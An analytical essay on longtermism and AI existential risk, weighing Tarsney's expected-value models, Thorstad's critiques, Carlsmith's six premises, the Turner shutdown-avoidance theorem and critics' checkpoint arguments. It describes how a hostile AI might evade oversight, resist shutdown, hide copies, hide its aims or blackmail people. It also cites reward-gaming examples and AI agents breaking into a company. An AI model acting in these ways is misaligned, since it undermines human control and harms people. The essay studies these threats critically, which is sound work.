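Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 settlements each have a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 10 per cent in the first century and over 99 per cent within fifty centuries. Fifty centuries is short compared with the billions of years that longtermists hope civilisation will last.

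The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the risk never changes. If the initial 10 per cent risk halved every century as people learned to prevent disasters, the total risk would be only about 18 per cent, however long civilisation lasted. Stone wrote that any event with some chance of happening in a given period is almost certain to happen eventually, but this does not hold if the chance falls quickly enough.

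The settlements must also have separate chances of failing. If "one in a million" means a one-in-a-million chance that the laws of physics permit the disaster at all, then all 100,000 settlements share the same uncertainty, and the total risk can't exceed one in a million no matter how many people try. Stone guessed that there is a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay is possible. He also assumed that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could cause anything that physics permits. Lukas Finnveden, replying to the post, gave the counterexample of a black hole heavier than the observable universe, which physicists can describe but nobody could build because there isn't enough matter.

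Another commenter, Buck, thought people would probably find a way to enforce laws across space, for instance by sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from breaking the law. If every settlement carried the same monitor, the settlements' risks would no longer be independent. Suppose the monitors have a 90 per cent chance of working everywhere and a 10 per cent chance of sharing a flaw that makes them prevent nothing. The risk over fifty centuries would fall from over 99 per cent to about 10 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining risk would come from that flaw.

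Stone had already considered something similar. He wanted a system of government that would spread at least as fast as the settlers, recognise every route to disaster and be impossible to overthrow. He remarked that some of these requirements basically describe God, and proposed banning interstellar travel until somebody had worked out how to build such a system. He and Buck both look to oversight, probably by AI, and disagree mainly about how hard it would be to get right, but neither has evidence from an AI that has governed a settlement.

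Jelle Donders suggested that people might escape vacuum decay by outrunning it. He reasoned that probes flying in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, so nothing could reach them all. Another commenter, Dan_Keys, corrected the physics. Two probes leaving the same point in opposite directions at 70 per cent of the speed of light move relative to each other at about 94 per cent of light speed, not 140 per cent, and vacuum decay would still gain on them. Donders accepted this and concluded that survivors might live only in a thin shell of space moving ahead of the decay.

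The expansion of the universe would eventually carry some settlements beyond the reach of even a disaster travelling at light speed, but Donders and Dan_Keys estimate that this is about 20 billion years away. Fleeing is a better defence against slower dangers. A swarm of hostile machines limited to half the speed of light could never catch a probe that left first at 80 per cent of light speed, provided the probe did not have to stop.

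Stone said in the comments that by "probably" he meant a chance of just over 50 per cent. That is much lower than the near-certainty in his main calculation, which assumes that galaxy-ending disasters are possible.

### Ranking the claims

The best-supported claim is that human extinction does not depend on space travel, because everyone lives on or near Earth. This does not settle whether an AI could kill everyone.

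There is some support for the claim that small machines could reach another star. Engineers have kept Voyager 1 working in space for decades, and no known law of physics forbids a much faster probe. There is less support for self-sustaining settlements, because they also require factories that can reproduce themselves or very large numbers of people living far from Earth, and nobody has demonstrated either. The largest population estimates used by longtermists depend on such settlements.

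An AI would need similar technology to spread through the galaxy, and would first have to defeat humanity. Stone's scenario, in which disaster is almost inevitable, has the least support. It requires thousands of settlements, a weapon or accident that may be physically impossible, and a risk that does not fall fast enough as people or AI systems learn to prevent such disasters.

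## Does extinction still come first if humanity stays on Earth?

Longtermists' largest population estimates assume that people or machines will settle other stars. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examined the case for preventing extinction with and without that assumption. He started from a common objection to longtermism, that the further ahead people look, the less they can predict what their actions will do. He asked whether the potential gains grow faster than our predictable influence on the future shrinks.

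For the sake of argument, he accepts that people should add up everyone's welfare, give every outcome a precise probability and choose the action with the highest expected value. Where the facts are uncertain, he mostly picks numbers unfavourable to longtermism. His calculation is therefore a fairly hard test of longtermists' factual claims, but it does not test their ethics.

### Four conditions for a lasting difference

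Tarsney considers actions meant to put the world into a better state that then lasts. Such an action has great long-run value only if it meets four conditions:

1. Importance: the better state is much better than the worse one.
2. Tractability: people can noticeably raise the chance of the better state.
3. Persistence of the better state: once the world is in it, the world tends to stay there.
4. Persistence of the worse state: without the action, the world would have stayed in the worse state for a long time.

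Burying a corrosion-proof object deep underground meets every condition except importance. The effect of a political reform can easily fail to persist, because a later government may repeal it or somebody else might have introduced it a few years later anyway. Preventing extinction is more likely to have a lasting effect, since an extinct species does not return. For this reason, Tarsney thinks reducing existential risk may be worth more than reforming institutions or changing people's values. But another intelligent species could evolve after humans went extinct, so the Earth might not remain without a civilisation for ever.

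### Two models of the future

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements in poor countries would save about 333 lives, which he converts to 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in good health. The alternative is research on preventing existential catastrophes, such as pandemics caused by new pathogens. He counts only the research benefits that arrive more than 1,000 years from now.

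Let $p$ be the amount by which the research raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists at that point. The benefit lasts until another event cancels it. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway, or a new civilisation might have arisen if humanity had died out. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events", and $r$ is their expected number per year. If $r$ is constant, the chance that none has happened after $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$.

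In his steady state model, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing:

$$EV = p\,v_e\int_0^{t_f} e^{-rt}\,dt$$

Here $v_e$ is the value of a year of civilisation on Earth, which he sets at 6 billion QALYs, about what he thinks it is today. The calculation stops at $t_f$, 500 million years from now, roughly the earliest the Sun could make the Earth uninhabitable.

In his cubic growth model, settlers spread from the Earth in all directions at a constant speed:

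$$EV = p\int_0^{t_f}\left(v_e + v_s\,n\big(s(t-t_l)\big)\right)e^{-rt}\,dt$$

The function $n(x)$ gives the number of stars within $x$ light years of Earth. Settlement begins at time $t_l$, which Tarsney sets at 1,000 years from now, and advances at speed $s$, a tenth of the speed of light. The average star supports 300 million people, so $v_s$ is 300 million QALYs per star per year. The calculation covers the next 100 trillion years, until the last stars burn out. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so a civilisation that has expanded for twice as long has about eight times as many stars, at least while it remains inside the Milky Way.

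To estimate $p$, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by at least one percentage point if everybody worked on nothing else for that whole time. One million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so $p = 2 \times 10^{-14}$. He considers this value almost certainly far too pessimistic. Other estimates he cites imply values as high as $10^{-7}$, five million times larger.

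Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, in a 2022 critique of the paper, object that a sceptic would reject this way of finding $p$, because a humanity able to devote itself to one goal for 1,000 years would already be living in a utopia and is a strange guide to what $1 million can do now. They also point out that the research could backfire. Their main complaint is that Tarsney allows for cancelling events only after the first 1,000 years, although a sceptic would doubt that anyone can foresee the effects of a grant even ten years ahead. Tarsney sets $p$ very low to cover those doubts, but nobody can check whether it is low enough.

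### One calculation, with and without other stars

Suppose a cancelling event happens once every 10,000 years on average, so $r = 10^{-4}$. On Earth, each year of extra survival is worth $p\,v_e = 2 \times 10^{-14} \times 6 \times 10^9 = 0.00012$ QALYs. The benefit lasts 10,000 years on average, so the $1 million buys 1.2 QALYs, compared with 10,000 from the vitamin A.

With interstellar expansion, settlers have reached about $9.2 \times 10^{-8}\,t^3$ stars after $t$ years. The integral of $t^3e^{-rt}$ over all future time is $6/r^4$, which gives

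$$2 \times 10^{-14} \times 3 \times 10^8 \times 9.2 \times 10^{-8} \times \frac{6}{(10^{-4})^4} \approx 33{,}000 \text{ QALYs}$$

The same research now does three times as much good as the vitamin A. The most valuable moment comes after 30,000 years, when the settlers have about 2.5 million stars, even though there is only a 5 per cent chance that the benefit has lasted that long.

The table converts Tarsney's results for both models into QALYs. In every row, the vitamin A is worth 10,000.

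| Average time between cancelling events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 years | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 100,000 years | 12 | 332 million |
| 1 million years | 120 | 474 billion |
| 100 million years | 11,900 | $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ |

The research beats the vitamin A in the cubic growth model if $r$ is below about 0.000135 per year, or one event every 7,400 years. In the steady state model, $r$ must be below 0.000000012 per year, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks a civilisation could plausibly meet the first limit. He considers the second extremely demanding, because the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may alone exceed that limit.

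The steady state result depends heavily on $p$. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the future Solar System supported 100 times as much welfare as the Earth does today, the research would have the higher expected value whenever $r$ was below about 0.006 per year, or roughly a 45 per cent chance of a cancelling event every century. The Stern Review on the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, as Matthew Rendall notes in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024). At that rate, the research has the higher expected value on the more generous numbers above, even if humanity never leaves the Solar System. On Tarsney's original numbers it has the lower expected value, even if humanity settles the stars.

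### What small probabilities do to the result

Nobody knows the value of $r$, or whether humanity will leave the Earth. Tarsney therefore argues for averaging over the possibilities instead of choosing one model. He thinks it would be overconfident to give interstellar expansion less than a one in 1,000 chance. He would also give at least a one in 1,000 chance that, if expansion happens, cancelling events are as rare as one in a million years.

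The joint probability is one in a million. But the benefit in that case is 474 billion QALYs, so it adds 474,000 QALYs to the expected value of the research, 47 times as much as the vitamin A provides. If people also assign a one in a million chance that settlers will surround stars with computers that run $10^{25}$ happy minds each, the research is more than 100 billion times better than the vitamin A.

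Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds if people simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible views, it holds only because of tiny probabilities of vast payoffs. In the example without computer minds, the chance that the $1 million makes the difference and the favourable future follows is about one in 50 billion billion. The question of whether anyone should act on such a small probability is known as the problem of fanaticism. The problem is milder for people who expect interstellar expansion and think $1 million can do much more than Tarsney assumes.

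The small probabilities are hard to defend. An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested that the chance of computer minds on that scale, or of travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light, might be as low as $10^{-1000}$, which would remove those scenarios from the calculation. Tarsney replied that this was overconfident, but conceded that the evidence does not settle the matter. Friedman and colleagues think his treatment of uncertainty is biased in favour of longtermism because of what it assumes about the value of space settlement. To get the figure for computer minds, he has to assume that settlement is at worst neutral on average in all the less favourable scenarios. If most settlements were miserable, preventing extinction could do harm.

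### The "time of perils"

Tarsney allows that the next few centuries may be unusually dangerous, because he starts counting benefits only after 1,000 years. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examines that dangerous period in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He argues that people who think existential risk is very high have less reason to think reducing it is astronomically important.

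In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value $v$ and carries the same risk of extinction $q$. (Thorstad writes $r$ for this risk, but it is a risk per century and covers only extinction.) A humanity that survives the present century can then expect a future worth $v/q$, counting this century. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of survival by $fq$. The value of the reduction is

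$$fq \times \frac{v}{q} = fv$$

Halving the risk of extinction is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. But cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth only a tenth as much at 20 per cent as at 2 per cent, because when the risk is higher, the people saved will probably die in a later catastrophe.

Even if humanity settles space, the argument for putting extinction first still depends on a low risk per century. Thorstad also considers a future in which value grows with the cube of time from the start. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 75 million times if it is 0.2 per cent. Tarsney's cubic growth model supports the same conclusion, with a break-even rate equivalent to a risk of about 1.3 per cent per century, far below 20 per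 cent.

Thorstad thinks longtermists' best reply is to claim that humanity is living through a "time of perils". On this view, which he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, new technologies have made the present very dangerous, but the risk will fall sharply if humanity survives. The table gives the value, in present centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent.

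| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The large fall in danger also has to come soon. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should take great care to survive, but the second is almost certain to die whatever she does and might do better to enjoy the days she has.

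He considers three reasons to expect a short time of perils and finds none strong enough. One is that humanity might become wiser, but neither Sagan nor Ord explained how this would reduce risk so much. A world government, for example, would care about everybody instead of one country's citizens. But India and China each already contain over 15 per cent of the world's population, so unification would multiply the importance of humanity's survival to their governments by less than seven.

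Humanity might also become rich enough to spend far more on safety, as the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner models consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about risks from technology. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, a machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

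The third reason is space settlement. Settling a second planet would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimated the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligent machine capable of taking control of all life on Earth.

Rendall replied in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that longtermists do not need every settlement to be safe, because if there were enough settlements, a few survivors would be enough for a long future. Misaligned AI could travel between worlds as a signal, but somebody at the other end would have to receive it. Some settlers would leave to get away from everyone else, and they might cut off communication or use their own superintelligence to guard against intruders.

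One commenter answered that a hostile AI could attack a distant colony even if no one there received a signal, because sending an automated weapon is easier than sending colonists. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to pursue hermits across the Solar System, and that the defenders might see the weapon coming. The commenter replied that an AI that wanted every available resource for computing would have the same reason to attack a colony near Pluto as to kill isolated islanders on Earth. So dispersal might well fail to stop an AI capable of causing extinction on Earth.

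Rendall's argument also has a problem with timing. Settlements in the outer Solar System might come fairly soon, but they would be within a hostile AI's reach. Settlements around many other stars would be harder to attack, but would probably take thousands of years to build. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the safety that follows has almost no value in Thorstad's table.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils. A well-behaved superintelligence might detect engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, all without leaving Earth. Nobody has shown that such a system is possible, but anyone who expects AI powerful enough to kill everyone can't easily dismiss the idea.

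Even a modest probability that the time of perils will be short makes a large difference to the value of reducing extinction risk. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 per cent after two centuries, and a 90 per cent chance that it never does, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life. Thorstad's argument therefore succeeds only if people should be very confident that the danger will continue.

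### What remains of the case for AI safety

Spending on AI safety can still do more good than the vitamin A if humanity stays on Earth and the danger never passes. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 million spent on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk every century for ever, survivors of this century can expect five centuries in total, worth 3 trillion QALYs at Tarsney's 6 billion a year. One 100-millionth of that is 30,000 QALYs, three times what the vitamin A provides.

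This result needs neither starships nor a time of perils, but it does need the guess about AI safety to be roughly right.

If only people alive now count, each dollar spent on preventing extinction has to reduce the risk by more to be worth prioritising. Friedman and colleagues suppose that extinction would cost each of seven billion people about 40 years of life, or 280 billion QALYs in total (they wrote 28 billion, which is a slip). To do more good than the same spending on vitamin A, $1 million would have to reduce the risk by at least one in 28 million within those people's lifetimes. Greaves and MacAskill's guess implies a reduction about 3.6 times too small. Shulman and Thornley get a more favourable result for people now alive because they estimate that spending on AI can achieve much more.

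Without interstellar expansion, longtermists can no longer claim that almost any reduction in extinction risk is worth more than helping people today. Suppose cancelling events come once every 100,000 years. In Tarsney's model with expansion, $1 million spent on research is worth more than the vitamin A even if it reduces the risk by only one in a billion billion. If humanity stays on Earth, the reduction has to be at least one in 60 billion. A longtermist who expects humanity to stay on Earth therefore needs evidence that AI safety research works, because the conclusion no longer survives very large errors about how much the research achieves.

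Tarsney's example also fits some AI catastrophes badly. He counts the future as saved if any intelligent civilisation exists, including one made entirely of machines. If a misaligned AI killed everyone and then built a lasting civilisation, preventing this would have no value in his example. Including that value would require estimating how much better a human future would be than the AI's.

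## What makes a threat speculative?

If humanity stays on Earth, the value of AI safety work depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and many critics say that any estimate is speculation. A threat is speculative if at least one of the steps leading to it has not been demonstrated. Both an AI takeover and an attack by self-copying starships meet that definition, though the starship attack is much harder to believe. Five tests help to tell such cases apart. They combine points that recur on both sides of the debate and are not an established scale.

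### Five tests

1. Has anyone observed the mechanism? Seeing the whole sequence, from the AI's output to the injured person, counts for more than seeing parts of it in different places.
2. How many steps has nobody demonstrated? Each gap is another place where the story could fail.
3. Does any step need a capability that does not exist? Some steps remain undemonstrated only because nobody has tried them, while others need a machine that nobody can yet build.
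4. Can anyone check the claim before the outcome? If people can test a forecast only by waiting for the disaster, they have no chance to correct it.
5. Are there comparable past cases? Without them, nobody can estimate a probability by counting.

| Test | Wrongful arrest after a false face match | AI-assisted pathogen attack | AI takeover on Earth | Threat spread by interstellar probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
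| Mechanism observed? | Yes, from start to finish | In part | Only in small parts, such as AI agents breaking into a company | No |
| Undemonstrated steps | None | A few, including AI making the difference in a real attack | Several | Nearly all |
| Missing capability? | No | Perhaps not for many deaths; unknown for extinction | Yes, the ability to overpower humanity | Yes, self-copying machines and very fast probes |
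| Checkable beforehand? | Yes, by measuring the software's errors | Partly, by testing how much AI helps with harmless laboratory work | Partly, by testing AI systems for the abilities and behaviour a takeover needs | Barely |
| Comparable past cases? | Yes | Attacks and outbreaks, none of which caused extinction | None involving AI | None |

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and co-workers used a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. The experiment is only partial evidence for a threat from AI-designed pathogens, because a toxic chemical does not reproduce or spread between people. Applying similar methods to a virus would be an extrapolation, and someone would still have to make and release the virus.

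None of the tests concerns the stakes. A takeover gets the same answers whether the loss is eight billion lives or Bostrom's $10^{52}$.

The second test is the hardest to apply, because the number of steps depends on how finely someone divides the story. "An AI takes over the world" could be one step or twenty. Anyone using the test has to write the steps down.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

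In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned a probability to each premise of one version of the AI takeover story to see how likely the whole story looked. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

His argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, but not necessarily at every task. It also makes and carries out plans based on a reasonably accurate understanding of what it could achieve by gaining power over people.

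The table gives his premises, which all refer to the period before 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
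| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the fifth premise is his estimate of the chance that AI will disempower humanity if it has already done as much damage as about six Hurricane Katrinas and governments have failed to prevent that damage. It is not his estimate of the overall chance that AI will disempower humanity.

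He gave reasons for doubt at each stage. Instead of APS systems, companies might use collections of specialised tools that never plan as a single agent. Ordinary testing should reveal many faults before release, unless a system hides them. He also expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and noted that governments and companies have held back from human cloning and, in some countries, from nuclear power. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation and thought the less responsible developers would put pressure on everyone else.

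Because the six numbers multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. The next table shows some other changes.

| Change to the probabilities | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 rises from 65% to 100% | 7.9% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premise 3 falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| Premise 5 falls from 40% to 5% | 0.6% |
| Premises 1 to 5 all rise by ten percentage points | 12.0% |
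| Premises 1 to 5 all fall by ten percentage points | 1.8% |

Two readers who each stay within ten points of Carlsmith on every premise can reach totals that differ by more than a factor of six. His low and high estimates for the premises gave totals of about 1 and 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central figure moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising that figure to more than 10 per cent. He set the first premise, that APS systems will arrive by 2070, at 65 per cent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A reader who now considers that premise certain, and changes nothing else, gets a total of 7.9 per cent.

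Dividing the argument this way helps with the fourth test because people can check some premises long before others, though it does not supply missing evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches the premises to narrower claims. For example, it replaces strategic awareness with the claim that some systems will know that they are AIs and be able to tell training from real use. Researchers can test a model for this before its release, but they have no similar way to test whether a trillion-dollar accident would grow into a permanent loss of human control.

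### Two ways to misjudge a long argument

A conclusion that depends on several premises all being true is at most as likely as the least likely premise, and usually much less likely, because the probabilities multiply. Carlsmith gives none of his premises a probability below 40 per cent, and a reader who finds each of them plausible may wrongly assume that the conclusion is about equally plausible. There is good reason to distrust detailed stories about how AI will end the world, for the same reason. A precise date, a named company and a particular weapon make a story easier to picture but less likely, because each detail also has to come true.

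The opposite mistake is to multiply numbers that are too low. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 per cent chance, which makes less than 2 per cent overall. Trump won the nomination, but that alone proves little, since events with a 2 per cent chance do happen. Better evidence is that after Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's method gave him a 25 per cent chance while prediction markets gave him 74 per cent, according to a quotation in *the multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

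Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about extinction from AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People commit it mainly because they fail to use conditional probabilities. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than he first appeared, so his chances in the later stages should go up.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance that controlling advanced AI is hard. If it is hard, each of five steps towards disaster has a 90 per cent chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the five gives

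$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

But all five steps depend on the same unknown fact, so the correct calculation is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^5 + 0.5 \times 0.1^5 \approx 30\%$$

The careless method gives an answer almost ten times too low.

People who have learned to avoid overconfidence are reluctant to call any single step 90 or 95 per cent likely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that with enough steps, this reluctance can push the apparent probability of anything towards zero. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95 per cent, the chance that all ten happen is 60 per cent. Someone who cautiously says 85 per cent for each step gets 20 per cent.

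Finally, a catastrophe may happen by a route that the listed steps leave out. Carlsmith notes that somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive, or that a system too limited to count as APS might still seek power. If his six probabilities are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out catastrophes in which people use obedient AI to do harm.

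Listing many routes to disaster can also make the estimated risk too high. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses this error, the reverse of Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy. Ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a total chance of 40 per cent. If the true chance of each is 1 per cent, the total is under 10 per cent. If every route requires the same breakthrough, the total cannot exceed the chance of that breakthrough.

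Carlsmith conditioned each premise on the earlier ones. As a check, he also tried a version with only three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and the result was again about 5 per cent. He acknowledged that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also worried that the whole picture seemed a very specific way for the future to go, and that most of the people he discussed it with had chosen to work on AI risk because it already concerned them.

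### Would an AI seek that much power?

The third and fourth premises draw much of their support from the idea of instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, money, resources and continued existence will usually help it, so agents with very different goals may all seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this idea runs together three claims:

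1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The takeover argument depends on the claim that an AI would try to seize power, but many writers defend only the claim that power would be useful for many goals. Thorstad would find more money useful for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI may similarly have many goals, and some may give it reason not to seize power.

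One common reply is that developers will fail to give AI the right goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that seeks a cure for cancer by giving everyone alive tumours to run more trials. Real systems have pursued the wrong goals in simpler tasks. One that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

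Thorstad accepts that AI will often be misaligned to some degree, for example by slightly overvaluing green tea. But disempowering humanity would take an AI that gave human welfare far too little weight, or gave some other goal so much weight that nothing could outweigh it. He thinks such gross errors are less likely with modern language models because these have learned a great deal about what people value. When he asked one such model, GPT-4o, whether it would spread tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

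That exchange is weak evidence about a future superintelligence. It shows that a chatbot can recognise an atrocity described to it, but not how an agent will act when working alone on a long task. A system hiding its aims would give the same answer, and Thorstad himself says that misaligned systems may have an incentive to deceive. His stronger point is that no known failure comes close to the one the takeover argument requires. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was much more serious than a hoard of unused keys, but still very far from an attempt to rule the world.

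Some researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known of these theorems in 2021. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The power it has in state $s$ is, roughly, how well it can expect to do from there:

$$\text{Power}_c(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim c}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

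Here $R$ is one possible assignment of rewards to states, and $c$ gives the probability of each assignment. $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can obtain starting from state $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change.

Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options give an agent more power under "most" assignments of reward. "Most" means that if the same rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the state with fewer. For example, suppose an agent can shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of three other states. If four different rewards are assigned to these four states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward a quarter of the time,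 so a patient agent that maximises its reward avoids shutdown the other three quarters of the time.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the best strategies would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

His second objection is that the danger would be easy to remove. Developers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. With ten of these states in the example above, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in ten of the 13 shuffles. The theorem would then imply that most agents choose to count sheep forever. If that seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep as much the same, then counting states is a poor way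 to predict whether it would avoid shutdown.

Thorstad's last and most important objection is that showing a set of values is mathematically possible does not show that an agent could easily have had it. He would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. The values he places on these two acts could be swapped mathematically, but his actual values came from his upbringing, not from random assignment. An AI's goals will similarly depend on how its developers train it.

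This is a convincing reason not to rely on the theorem. But nobody has shown that training will give a much more capable system the right goals either, so the probability of the step is still uncertain. Thorstad doesn't give his own figure. If a reader accepted his arguments and lowered the probability of the third premise to 10 per cent and the fourth to 30, the estimated chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 would fall from 5.1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

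### Physical limits and chances to intervene

Other critics accept for the sake of argument that a superintelligence might be hostile, and ask how it could cause human extinction. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 Noema article by four AI researchers including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, looks at how one species has driven another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. Intelligence was not the deciding factor. For example, the spread of plants probably contributed to a Devonian mass extinction that removed three quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants.

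Richards and colleagues find that none of the three mechanisms fits AI at present. AI relies on people for its electricity, chips and cables rather than competing with them for resources. Before it could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the repair of all of them. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so they expect this to take a long time and to give people many chances to stop. Until then, they argue, a superintelligence would presumably want to keep humanity alive, much as people want to keep the plants that produce their oxygen.

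This is a good objection to stories in which a newly built AI deliberately kills everyone within days and then carries on running. It is weaker against other threats. People could use AI to make a pathogen, and an AI with a short-term goal might not need its power supply to last. An AI that needed human workers could also still rule them. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and blackmail among the ways an AI might get human labour. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might manipulate people into working for it, and recommend the kind of training and software that already protects people from fraud.

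Their essay also helps with the fourth test. A fully automated supply chain would be hard to miss, so its absence is evidence that one kind of takeover is not yet possible. They call such milestones "checkpoints" and think reaching one would show that the threat had become more credible.

Swoboda and colleagues turned the idea of checkpoints into a formal argument. In this argument, a dangerous superintelligence could arise only after people had passed several points where they could intervene. They could refuse to build it, keep control of its resources, stop short of a fully automated economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. The argument's conclusion is that humanity can prevent the disaster.

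Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints offer little protection once superintelligence arrives, because such a system could hack into weapons, make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and hide copies of itself. But they infer these powers largely from the definition of a superintelligence as something far better than humans in virtually every field. Carlsmith, who is more cautious, notes that even very capable systems might need large amounts of computing power, laboratory experiments and factories, which take time and are hard to hide. The claim that an AI could defeat every safeguard is therefore itself speculative.

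Some of the better evidence about extinction risk from advanced AI concerns the decision to build it. Researchers find it difficult to predict what a new model will be able to do, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for in March 2023. This shows that companies don't always stop when they have the opportunity, but a single voluntary request is weak evidence of what they would do under a binding law or after a disaster.

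Multiplying the failure rates of successive checkpoints can make them seem more reliable than they are. Suppose there are five checkpoints and people fail at each one 20 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, a dangerous system gets past all five about once in 3,000 attempts. If a single cause, such as commercial pressure, makes people fail at all five together, the system gets past them once in five attempts.

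Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct the Argument from Human Frailty, whose premise is that AI is dangerous only when people are careless, ignorant or malicious. On this view, society already has good reasons to reduce those failings, and doing so would also reduce any existential risk, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting familiar human weaknesses would prevent many serious harms, but they reject the conclusion that people should neglect superintelligence scenarios. Scientists working separately might each behave responsibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument could call their lack of coordination a human weakness too, but then every technological accident counts as one and the argument gives no guidance. Finding out which weaknesses matter most for superintelligence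 would also require studying those neglected scenarios. Some weaknesses may also be impossible to correct in time.

Requiring human error does not make a threat much more speculative, because carelessness by the people in charge is among the most plausible steps in an AI catastrophe.

### From catastrophe to extinction

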